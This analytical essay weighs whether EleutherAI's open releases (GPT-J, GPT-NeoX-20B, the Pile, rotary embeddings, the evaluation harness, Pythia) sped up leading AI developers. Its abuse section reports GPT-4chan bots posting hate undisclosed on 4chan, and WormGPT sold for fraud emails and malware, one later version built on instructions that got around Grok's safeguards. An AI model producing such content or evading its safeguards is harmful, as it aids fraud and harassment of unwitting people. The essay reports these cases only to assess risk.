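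The remaining four used no EleutherAI model, at least in their published versions. Nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post on the "logit lens", a way to read a model's provisional guesses layer by layer, is about GPT-2 and came out before EleutherAI had released any model. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined a collection of images and captions rather than a text generator, and found pornography and racist stereotypes in it.

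The other two are about memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models reproduce a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Removing duplicates before training cut reproduced text about twentyfold. They needed models with public training data, but they got them from Stanford and other research teams. Some of those models were trained on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data by Gokaslan, who also worked on the Brown University copy of GPT-2.

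Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured how much better a model predicts a document if it saw that document in training. They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, leaving out a random three quarters of the documents each time, and compared the models that had seen a document with those that had not. A single finished model, however open, could not have been used instead because the comparison requires models trained on different documents.

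| Work | EleutherAI model used | Would GPT-2 have served? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-Neo, GPT-J | No, its training text is private |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, alongside GPT-2 | Mostly |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Mostly |
| nostalgebraist | None | Yes, the post used it |
| Kandpal and colleagues | None | No, its training text is private |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | No, the method needs many new models |
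| Birhane and colleagues | None | Not applicable |

Black and colleagues may have meant public models in general, including GPT-2. That reading makes the list more accurate, though it still doesn't fit Birhane's work. But the list then becomes an argument for open models in general, and is much weaker evidence of what EleutherAI added.

The list is also incomplete, and one of the omitted studies supports EleutherAI's case. Black and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper that Razeghi and colleagues found GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in the Pile, its training text. This suggests that its answers were partly memorized rather than calculated. Black and colleagues could not repeat the check on FairSeq or GPT-3 because outsiders did not have the training data. The weights were valuable to Razeghi's study and Carlini's because the training data was available too.

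### Products

Companies also used GPT-J, and most of them wanted something OpenAI would not sell them. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, built one of its early text generators on GPT-J. It attracted people who had left AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3, after the game's makers began to filter players' stories under pressure from OpenAI. GPT-J was a weaker model than GPT-3, but OpenAI could not supervise how these customers used it.

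GPT-J also helped people whose languages the large developers had neglected. Gwern, a writer who keeps bibliographies on AI, links to a NovelAI article on adapting GPT-J to another language using little data, and to the group VietAI's Vietnamese version of the model.

In March 2023 the software company Databricks turned GPT-J into a chatbot called Dolly. Willison (2023) explains that Databricks fine-tuned it on 52,000 sample instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had prepared for their own chatbot, Alpaca. GPT-J had been "extremely difficult to interact with", but after the fine-tuning it felt much more like ChatGPT. The new element was the Stanford data, since GPT-J itself was almost two years old. This is worrying for releases in general, because the people who publish a model judge it by what it can do at the time, and somebody may later find a cheap way to get much more out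 of it.

Nomic AI's GPT4All-J, a chatbot for ordinary computers, followed in April 2023. Nomic had built its first version on LLaMA, a stronger model from Meta, but switched to GPT-J because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use and GPT-J's allowed it. By then the licence was GPT-J's main attraction, but the attraction didn't last, and the second Dolly, released the same month, used EleutherAI's newer Pythia models. The chip maker Cerebras still offers ready-made settings for training GPT-J on its hardware, including a set for further pretraining.

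These products are all examples of diffusion. None of the companies built anything near the frontier with GPT-J, but they gave a useful technology to writers, Vietnamese speakers and small firms that had little access to it, or none on terms they liked. It is hard to see whom most of these products harmed, unless one counts each new user of AI as a harm.

### Abuse

GPT-J was trained only to predict text, so it had no safeguards for an abuser to remove. EleutherAI warned that it could unexpectedly produce offensive material, and recommended that a person check its output before publishing it.

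In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 134.5 million posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism. He then used the resulting model, which he called GPT-4chan, to run bots on the same board. The bots, which were not identified as bots, made about 15,000 posts in the first day and more than 30,000 in total. Kilcher also put the model's weights on Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads.

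Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done, and more than 300 people signed it. They accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it, but called it irresponsible to release the bots on people who did not know about them. Kilcher replied that it was a prank, that his bots were mild by the board's standards, and that his critics alleged harm but could not name any.

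He was probably right that the bots did little damage there, because the board's users were already writing many such posts. The same method would do more harm on a forum where people don't expect abuse. One man with a public dataset had produced thousands of hateful posts a day. Leahy had played down this kind of easy automation when he argued that a troll farm would be easier. Kilcher could have tried it with GPT-2, but its posts would have been less coherent and users might have spotted them sooner.

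In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling a chatbot called WormGPT on criminal forums as a tool for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software, and that it was built on GPT-J. The claim about GPT-J seems to come from the seller. It is plausible, since GPT-J was free and was not trained to refuse requests, but customers of a private service can't easily tell which model it runs on.

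It is also unclear how good the tool was. SlashNext asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a false invoice, and found the result very persuasive. But SlashNext sells protection against such emails, and this was a single test. Some people on the forums thought the tool was weak or a scam. The seller shut it down in August 2023, complaining of too much publicity.

Later criminal tools seem to have been built on other models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. It traced one to Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The people behind the first had found instructions that got around Grok's safeguards, so they did not need a model's weights. The original WormGPT seller could also have done without GPT-J, because copies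 of the stronger LLaMA had been circulating online since March 2023.

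## Whether GPT-NeoX-20B sped up other developers

EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model of its volunteer years, on 2 February 2022, eight months after GPT-J. The model had 20 billion parameters. Black and colleagues believed it was the largest dense language model (one that uses all its weights on every token) that anyone could download. CoreWeave supplied 96 high-end graphics processors. The training run took about eleven weeks, and trial runs and tests took about half that time. EleutherAI published the code, the final weights and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints.

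EleutherAI (2022) delayed the public download of GPT-NeoX-20B by a week to thank the donors of the computing power. During that week, people could use the model through GooseAI, a commercial service that CoreWeave ran with the company behind NovelAI. CoreWeave (2022) advertised the model to businesses as well as researchers, so the release included commercial use from the first day.

### How good the model was

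The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Black and colleagues measured on four tests. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and ARC Challenge contains difficult school science questions. FairSeq is a family of models that Meta released two months before GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | FairSeq (13 billion) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
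| Winogrande | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| TriviaQA | 17.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 34.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 |

GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly weaker than the full GPT-3, which was then almost two years old, though it did better on occasional tasks such as two-digit subtraction, where it got 68% right and GPT-3 got 58%. It was slightly better overall than the largest FairSeq model, scoring higher on 22 of 32 evaluations and lower on four, with the other six too close to call.

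GPT-NeoX-20B can have made little difference to people who only wanted a capable model to download, because they could have used Meta's FairSeq model instead. Researchers who needed the training data or the checkpoints gained the most from the release, and Meta had not published the training data for FairSeq.

### The argument about who gains

In an appendix to their paper, Black and colleagues answered the objection that researchers with no interest in safety could use EleutherAI's models just as well. They thought the risk of speeding up capabilities research was small because the companies that pursued capabilities most aggressively already had stronger models and so had little to learn from GPT-NeoX-20B. They also repeated EleutherAI's 2021 argument that OpenAI had revealed the main secret when it showed that bigger models work. They considered the details of building such a model much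 less important, since many groups had built one within two years.

They then argued that the gains would go mainly to people with less money and fewer computers. Far fewer researchers at the leading companies worked on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities, so safety researchers were less likely to have a good model already, and a public one would help them more.

This argument works only if a larger share of safety researchers than of capabilities researchers works outside the leading companies, and the paper gives no figures for those shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of capabilities researchers work at a company with a better model, but only 30% of safety researchers do. The release then gives something new to 70% of the safety field and 10% of the capabilities field. But if most capabilities researchers also work outside the leading companies, at universities and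 start-ups, both fields gain by a similar percentage and the advantage for safety disappears. Black and colleagues compared the number of safety researchers inside the companies with the number of capabilities researchers there, but a small field can have few people inside those companies even if most of its people work there.

It is also doubtful that the people with the least money gained much. Running the model took two top-of-the-range gaming graphics cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning it took far more. A start-up with investors could pay for that hardware. Black and colleagues acknowledged that real access to large models also requires access to hardware, and invited researchers without it to get in touch.

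They suggested that language models might help people brainstorm alignment ideas, or even write alignment papers for people to review, but noted that this safety research might also speed up capabilities.

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper defends the release of a model that was well behind the best ones, not the release of open models in general. It says the case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urges anyone with a powerful model to think carefully about what to publish, how and when.

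### Cottier's estimates

The most detailed outside check on this argument is Ben Cottier's study of how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to another, summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research in 2022, during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities. He made case studies of nine models from public sources and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He judged two models in the study, including GPT-NeoX-20B, to be clearly weaker than GPT-3.

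Cottier could not observe what would have happened if developers had published more or less than they did, so for each question he gave a best guess and, usually, a range he was 90% confident contained the true answer. In the table, OPT-175B is Meta's copy of GPT-3, and BLOOM is a public model of similar size from an international research project. Both came out a few months after GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Change | What it speeds up | Best guess | 90% range |
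|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3's training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3's training code | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it are already public | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Other groups publish training code a year or more late | New models from the leading developers | No more than 1 month (90% confident) | – |
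| Researchers get wide access to OPT and BLOOM | Performance on downstream tasks | Half a month | 0 to 2 months |

Downstream tasks are the jobs people give a finished model, such as answering questions or summarising a document. Cottier thought access to OPT and BLOOM would not significantly affect progress in pretraining itself.

None of these figures measures what GPT-NeoX-20B did for other developers. The estimates about GPT-3's code and about data concern help that EleutherAI and Meta did not get. The half-month estimate comes closest, but it concerns two models almost nine times as large. The effect of GPT-NeoX-20B on downstream tasks was probably even smaller, although people could download it three months before OPT appeared.

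Cottier's reasoning about the code shows how rough the figures are. EleutherAI began writing the GPT-NeoX code in December 2020 and released the model 14 months later. Cottier thought that having GPT-3's code would have saved EleutherAI a good part of the programming, though the team would still have had to adapt it to CoreWeave's machines. Meta's logbook for OPT covers only about eleven weeks, so Meta had much less time to save.

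He attributed the difference between two months and two weeks to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. That seems right, but the difference is smaller relative to the length of each project. Two months is about 14% of EleutherAI's 14 months, and two weeks is about 18% of Meta's eleven weeks. EleutherAI's volunteers also worked part-time, so any delay took more calendar time. The estimates therefore support the idea that open code saves small groups more time, but they don't show that it saves them a larger share of the work.

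These are one analyst's judgements, and Rethink Priorities warns that many of the conclusions rest on logic and intuition with little hard evidence, and that Cottier had low confidence in many of the numbers. For example, EleutherAI copied many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to test alternatives on a model that size. In one part of the study Cottier estimated that this saved two weeks, and in another, one month. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so the difference matters little, but it is a reason not to treat any of the best guesses as precise.

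He also consulted Black and Biderman, who had led the GPT-NeoX project, so his study is not wholly independent of EleutherAI. But he had no obvious wish to excuse open releases, since he thought it would be good on the whole if leading developers became more secretive, and he advised developers not to publish large new datasets. He therefore had good reason to look for signs that open models had sped up the leading developers, and he found no strong ones.

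### Why a late copy barely moves the frontier

DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, finished training its Gopher model in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Cottier judged Gopher better than GPT-3. DeepMind therefore had a much stronger model more than a year before EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B for download. Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, two months after that release.

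Companies in that position can learn little from a weaker model's weights. Developers normally pretrain a new, larger model from random weights, so an older model's weights save almost none of the cost. Cottier found that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train at that scale. Downloading a model provides neither. The download may provide code, but the leading developers already had their own.

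In 2020 those developers needed evidence that a much larger model would be worth the cost. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, someone else would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, and possibly as little as one month or as many as 18. He thought late releases of code sped up the leaders by a month at most. If he is roughly right, Black and colleagues were correct that the important secret was already public. His figures also point in the same direction as EleutherAI's 2021 claim that the GPT-3 paper did over 99% of the damage, but they don't support a number that extreme.

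Help mostly went from large companies to EleutherAI. Its code built on free software from Nvidia and Microsoft, its training settings came largely from OpenAI, and CoreWeave provided the computers. Cottier lists three things that most sped up the development of models like GPT-3: publicity about GPT-3, donated computing power, and open software for training large models. Other groups' weights are not on the list. The best example of EleutherAI helping a large company is the Pile, its dataset, which supplied part of the text Meta used to train OPT. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, but he was unsure because Meta also used other datasets and free data can cause more trouble than it saves.

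A late copy lets people who had no such model before try new prompts, fine-tune it for their own purposes and study its behaviour. Cottier expected wide access to OPT and BLOOM to at least double the amount of research of this kind. But he estimated a gain of only half a month, because researchers could already study GPT-3's behaviour through OpenAI's API and other public models were about to appear. The extra research would mostly have repeated what people could learn in other ways, so more people gained access to the capability but it didn't advance much.

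### When the argument fails

An open model helps developers who don't already have one as good. For GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, these were mostly university groups, small companies and hobbyists, because it came out 20 months after GPT-3 and was still weaker than GPT-3. An open model only a few months behind the best closed one could also help well-funded companies catch up.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, as measured by an index that combines the results of many tests. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

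Even at four months, a company with a better model gains little from the weights alone. Releasing them is more likely to affect the frontier through competition. Cottier listed the size of the leader's advantage and the number of serious contenders among the most important things that diffusion can change, and he thought both affect how fast developers move. If a company knows that customers can soon get something similar for free, it has a reason to release its next model sooner. GPT-NeoX-20B was too weak to put that pressure on OpenAI or Google. The main premise of Black and colleagues' argument was that the leaders were far ahead, so a developer who publishes a model close to the frontier today can't rely on it.

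The argument also fails if a release contains a method that leading developers don't know, because they can adopt the method even if the released model is old and weaker than their own. Cottier made this exception himself, saying that code released late would matter if it included a major efficiency improvement that was new even to a top developer. He had not seen a convincing example among his nine cases.

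In March 2022, DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that training smaller models on more text would cut the computing power needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Other developers could benefit from this finding without DeepMind publishing any weights, and to a leading developer it was far more useful than a copy of GPT-NeoX-20B.

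GPT-NeoX-20B mostly followed the designs of GPT-3 and GPT-J, but it included a smaller improvement of this type. In most models of the time, each layer ran its attention part first and its MLP afterwards. Wang's software for training GPT-J ran the two at the same time, which made training about 15% faster with little apparent effect on quality early in training. EleutherAI kept the change in GPT-NeoX-20B. A speedup of this size is useful to any developer, and it saves the most money for companies that spend the most on training.

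Outsiders can also discover new methods by experimenting on an open model. Cottier gave this little weight because he expected most progress to come from pretraining with more computing power and data. If improvements made after pretraining account for a large share of progress, his half-month estimate is probably too low for open models in general. Databricks' late success with GPT-J suggests that such improvements can matter a lot.

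### The forecast of a push for openness

Cottier noticed that other groups were publishing models in response to the leading developers' growing secrecy. EleutherAI, Meta and the makers of BLOOM had all complained that outsiders could not study large models properly. He called this push for openness "reactive" and predicted in late 2022 that it would last at least five more years.

He based the prediction on two others. He gave a 70% chance that throughout those five years at least one developer would be able to match the best models within a year and want to spread the technology. He gave an 80% chance that poorer groups would remain frustrated by their lack of access, and so create demand for open models. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 56%, so he was less sure of the overall forecast than of either part.

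After almost four years, the part about capability looks right. A lag of four months is well within his one-year limit, whereas Meta had needed about two years to match GPT-3. Test scores can overstate a model's ability, but there is also some evidence from practical work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable.

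It is harder to say whether the push is still reactive. A company may publish weights because it objects to secrecy, but it may also want to attract customers or take business from a competitor. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman proposed an open release partly to discourage other developers from making their own. Cottier correctly predicted that developers would keep releasing strong open models, but these releases don't show that he was right about the reason.

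The five years end in late 2027. He thought this source of open models would more likely than not shrink substantially after that, either because the leaders had pulled too far ahead or because the groups that published models had come to consider publishing too dangerous. The gap grew by about a month between Epoch AI's two measurements, which is too little to count as the start of such a trend.

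He also expected the leading developers to stay more than two years ahead of less well-funded groups in the models they could build. Universities and volunteers may still be that far behind in what they can build, but they can now download comparable models much sooner. It was almost two years after GPT-3, in 2022, before they could apply to download a model as good. In 2026, the wait for a model that matches the best closed ones is about four months.

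## The Pile, training methods and test software

Companies that already had stronger models had little use for GPT-NeoX-20B's weights. But EleutherAI also published its training data, its training methods and the software it used to build and test models, which were useful regardless of how good its own models were. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google each used at least one of these for models more than 25 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.

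### What went into the Pile

EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020, before any of its models. At the time, most developers relied heavily on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages of very mixed quality. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Pile* that models learn more general abilities from more varied text, so they combined 22 sources, 14 of which they had newly assembled or expanded.

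| Source | Share of the Pile |
|---|---|
| Filtered web pages from Common Crawl | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 14.4% |
| Books3 (books) | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users recommended) | 10.0% |
| Preprints, mostly in mathematics, physics and computing | 9.0% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 5.1% |
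| 14 smaller sources | 17.6% |

The shares allow for repetition, because EleutherAI counted the better sources more than once. Wikipedia, for example, appears three times.

Gao and colleagues built the Pile to train better models. They included code hoping to make models better at programming, and mathematical problems because large models were bad at mathematics. Building the Pile was therefore capabilities research, regardless of how safety researchers later used it.

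The paper also suggested how OpenAI might improve GPT-3. Gao and colleagues measured how much worse GPT-3 was at predicting each type of text than at predicting ordinary web pages. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so they subtracted the same difference for a small model they had trained on the Pile. A large remainder meant that GPT-3 had probably seen too little text of that type, and they wrote that such text would be an especially good addition to its training data. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the advice, but a volunteer group had given a leading developer useful information.

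They also trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting every type of text in the Pile, as expected, since its training data was similar. Its improved results on separate tests are better evidence that the mixture worked.

### Who trained on it

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a later family of EleutherAI models, lists four large models from other developers that used the Pile: Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, OPT from Meta, and the Chinese model WuDao. It doesn't give the share of each model's training data that came from the Pile.

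Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. The developers' paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), reports that 11 of the model's 15 datasets came from the Pile. Their combined weight in training was 61.5%. Wikipedia, a collection of old books, and Books3 had existed in similar form before the Pile, although a member of the Pile team made Books3. Without those three datasets, the share is still 41.5%.

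The companies also used the Pile to filter text they collected themselves. They downloaded two large batches of Common Crawl and trained a classifier, a small program that scores documents, to pick out the good pages. Its examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, Wikipedia and Books3, which they had all taken from the Pile. They then discarded about 80% of the text based on the classifier's scores. The remaining pages made up another 28.7% of the training mixture.

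Megatron-Turing NLG was a frontier model. It scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, against 78.9% for GPT-3 and 79.2% for DeepMind's Gopher, and the companies claimed the best results yet on LAMBADA. Leading developers have therefore gained something from the data that volunteers released.

AI21 Labs discussed the Pile at length in its Jurassic-1 paper but didn't say that it had trained the model on that dataset. EleutherAI found out by using the API to get Jurassic-1 to reproduce passages from its training data, and AI21 Labs then confirmed it privately. Other companies may have used the Pile without anyone noticing, so any list of known users may be incomplete.

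Cottier thought the Pile might have saved Meta more than a week. It probably saved Microsoft and Nvidia a few weeks, because they took much more from it than extra web pages, but they had plenty of engineers who could have done the same work. They could have filtered more of Common Crawl, since they had already built the software and needed only 270 billion tokens in total. They could also have used C4, a public collection of filtered web pages from Google, though the Pythia paper cites evidence that models trained on the Pile did better on later tests.

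### The takedown and the Common Pile

Books3 was a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a members-only file-sharing site. The books' authors had not agreed to this use, and much of the rest of the Pile was also under copyright. Copyright complaints later forced the Pile offline, but copies remained in use, as copies of released weights do. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) used a complete copy on Hyak, a university computing system, to study a method that briefly trains a model on similar passages before it makes a prediction.

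EleutherAI and researchers at other institutions published a replacement for the Pile in June 2025. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, more than nine times the size of the original. The researchers accepted only text that was out of copyright or whose owner had given permission for anyone to use, change and share it. This ruled out Hacker News, a discussion site included in the first Pile. It also ruled out collections whose licence labels they could not trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a false licence. To find enough usable text, they transcribed over 470,000 hours of YouTube videos, among other things.

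They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on text from the Common Pile, and both performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which had used a similar amount of computing power. Those Llama models dated from 2023, so the Common Pile did little to advance frontier capabilities. Developers willing to take the legal risk could also use larger collections of web text, such as FineWeb and Dolma.

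Safety researchers have more reason than companies to want data they can share legally, because a company that only wants a strong model doesn't need to show anyone its data. Kandpal and colleagues point out that public training data supports research on memorisation and how models learn, and that copyright limits what developers can publish. Public data also lets researchers remove dangerous subjects before training and test the effect, as EleutherAI later did. For these reasons, the Pile probably made more difference to safety researchers, even though it supplied far more text to companies.

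### Rotary position embeddings

Leading developers also adopted a technique that EleutherAI publicised but did not invent. It applies to attention, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The larger this total, called the dot product, the more information passes from the second token to the first. The dot product alone does not reflect word order, so "dog bites man" is hard to tell from "man bites dog". GPT-3 therefore learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the text and added it to the token at that position.

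Rotary position embeddings rotate the query and the key instead. In two dimensions, one can picture the query q as an arrow at angle α and the key k as an arrow at angle β. The model turns the query by mθ if its token is at position m, and the key by nθ if its token is at position n, where θ is a fixed angle. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so it becomes

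|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The positions now matter only through the distance m − n. If θ is 10 degrees, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 turns by 40, so the angle between them changes by 30 degrees. At positions 107 and 104 the change is still 30 degrees. The model can therefore treat a pair of words the same way wherever the pair occurs in a text.

Real queries and keys have many dimensions, which the model splits into pairs. It rotates each pair at a different speed, from one radian per position for the first pair to about a ten-thousandth of that for the last. The model uses the fast pairs to tell neighbouring words apart and the slow ones to measure distances of thousands of words.

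Jianlin Su described the method in Chinese blog posts in early 2021 and in a preprint that April. The same month, EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explained it in English, credited Su and said the aim was to bring the idea to more researchers. EleutherAI also published code that others could copy, and it compared the method with two alternatives. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The two columns are based on different texts, so figures are comparable only within a column.

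| Position method | About 125 million parameters | About 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 16.59 | 9.39 |
| Relative positions, as in Google's T5 | 16.46 | 9.23 |
| Rotary | 15.78 | 8.78 |

The larger model also learned about 30% faster than with GPT-3's method. The rotations added only 1–3% to the running time. These tests mattered because researchers had proposed many improvements to this type of model, but few had worked outside the original experiments.

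EleutherAI used rotary embeddings in GPT-J two months later. Google's PaLM also used them, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of designs. So did Meta's LLaMA, whose design *PaPaformer* (2025) describes as widely adopted in open models. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) calls the method a core component of modern models for language, images and 3D data. Later techniques build on it, including YaRN, which Nous Research and others developed for handling longer texts.

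EleutherAI can't take credit for most of this. Su had already published the idea in a preprint that any English-speaking researcher could read. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) applied it to speech recognition by July 2021, though EleutherAI's post had been online for three months by then. EleutherAI added a clear explanation, working code and evidence that the method still helped at over a billion parameters, which may have brought adoption forward by some months. A large company could have run the same tests in a few days once it knew about the idea, so most of the gain came from bringing the idea to such companies' attention.

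### The parallel layer

EleutherAI has a better claim to the parallel layer, which Wang and Komatsuzaki introduced in GPT-J. Most earlier models ran each layer in two steps:

h = x + Attention(LN(x))

y = h + MLP(LN(h))

Here x is the information that enters the layer and y is what leaves it. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard range. The MLP has to wait for the attention part because it works on h, which includes the result of the attention step. In GPT-J both parts work directly on x:

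y = x + Attention(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x))

The disadvantage is that the MLP can't use the attention step's output until the next layer. The advantage arises because developers train large models by splitting each layer across several processors, which must then exchange and add up their partial results. Black and colleagues explain that the older design requires this exchange after both the attention step and the MLP step, whereas the parallel design lets each processor add its own results first and exchange them once. That accounts for the 15% increase in training speed that Wang measured.

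PaLM also used the parallel layer. By a standard rough measure, parameters multiplied by training tokens, training PaLM took about 45 times as much computing as training GPT-NeoX-20B. If Google also gained 15%, EleutherAI's discovery saved it computing equal to more than six complete GPT-NeoX-20B training runs, much more than it saved EleutherAI.

EleutherAI advanced the frontier only slightly with the parallel layer. A training run that takes 60 days with it would take 69 without it. The idea is also simple enough that Google's engineers, who had good reason to look for such savings, might well have found it themselves.

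Black and colleagues, like Google, reported that the parallel layer made models with fewer than 6 billion parameters somewhat worse. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues found no such loss and used the parallel layer at every size.

### The GPT-NeoX library

The GPT-NeoX library, which EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, was probably less useful to leading developers. EleutherAI built it on Megatron and DeepSpeed, free packages for training models across many processors, which came from Nvidia and Microsoft respectively, so Nvidia and Microsoft already had its most important parts. EleutherAI used the library again for the Pythia models and still lists it among the infrastructure it provides to other researchers.

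Such software can save work for a university group or start-up that has processors but few engineers, whether it wants to study training or sell a product. These groups could also have started from Megatron and DeepSpeed, as EleutherAI did, though that took EleutherAI 14 months. The library probably had its largest effect through Pythia, which safety researchers have used heavily.

### How the Evaluation Harness scores a model

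Developers also need to know whether a change has made a model better. In 2021, EleutherAI published the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs standard tests on a model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that it can measure a model in three ways:

- **Likelihood.** For a multiple-choice question, the harness calculates how probable the model finds each answer. The most probable one counts as the model's choice.
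- **Perplexity.** The harness measures how well the model predicts a body of text.
- **Generation.** The model writes an answer, and the harness compares it with the correct one.

The harness calculates the likelihood of an answer by multiplying the probability of its first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This puts long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose the right answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a wrong answer has a single token with a probability of 0.3. The right answer scores only 0.25, so the harness marks the model wrong. If the tester uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, the right answer scores 0.5 and the harness marks the same model right.

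The question format can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues ran ARC Challenge, a school science test, in two formats. In one, the harness scored the text of each answer without showing the model the other options. In the other, the model saw all the options and had to choose a letter. Random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Answer text | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
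| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

GPT-NeoX-20B did little better than chance in the letter format because it often failed to follow it. On an easier version of the test, its score fell from 72.4% in the first format to 26.5% in the letter format. Biderman and colleagues admit that if the letter format had been standard in 2020, they might have concluded that the Pile was "garbage" and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

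### Competition or scrutiny

Two groups that use the same version of the harness with the same settings can compare their results. Microsoft and Nvidia based their tests of Megatron-Turing NLG on the harness for this reason, and added code for another existing test. The harness later became the usual way to report scores for open models.

The test software also served as the basis for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The ranking gave small developers a way to show that their models were good and a target to aim for. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned their models to match the exact format of the tests, down to the characters that separated one part of a question from the next. This raised their scores without making the models more capable. Many people who build open models came to judge how good a model was by the tests the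 leaderboard used.

The rules for adding tests also favour developers. When people disagree about how to run a test, the harness's first preference is the method most developers of large models use. Biderman and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that developers are harder to persuade than testers, and that outsiders who can't run a private model have to copy its developer's method to compare anything with its published scores.

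The harness also helps outsiders check developers' claims about open models, which they can download and test themselves. Biderman and colleagues describe test scores as "advertisements" and complain that developers grade their own models. The harness reports the margin of error by default, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as progress. It is less useful for closed models, because many companies' APIs don't reveal the probabilities that the likelihood method needs. Outsiders must then rely on written answers, which are harder to grade, or trust the company. The harness therefore allows much more scrutiny of open models than of the stronger closed ones.

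Safety researchers can use the test software in the same way, since it is designed to run any test on any model. Someone who writes a test for bias or dangerous knowledge can apply it to dozens of open models and let others repeat the work. However, this convenience can make a poor safety test more popular without making it more accurate. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models that appeared less biased on standard tests still showed strong bias in realistic medical and other high-risk settings.

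The harness has probably done more for competition than for checking developers' claims, because every developer needs to compare models repeatedly, whereas few people have the time and money to check other people's claims. But it was fairly easy to replace. Stanford's HELM does a similar job, and OpenAI has published its own testing code. Without EleutherAI, open-model developers would probably have settled on another program and tuned their models to that. The leading companies could always test their models privately, so they had less need of a public standard than the outsiders who wanted to check them.

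## Pythia and the research built on it

In spring 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of 16 language models for studying how such models learn. The group had built its earlier models to give outsiders something like GPT-3, but it built Pythia so that researchers could compare the suite's models with one another, and it accepted some loss of performance to make that possible. EleutherAI describes Pythia as the first suite of language models designed specifically for scientific research.

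### The design

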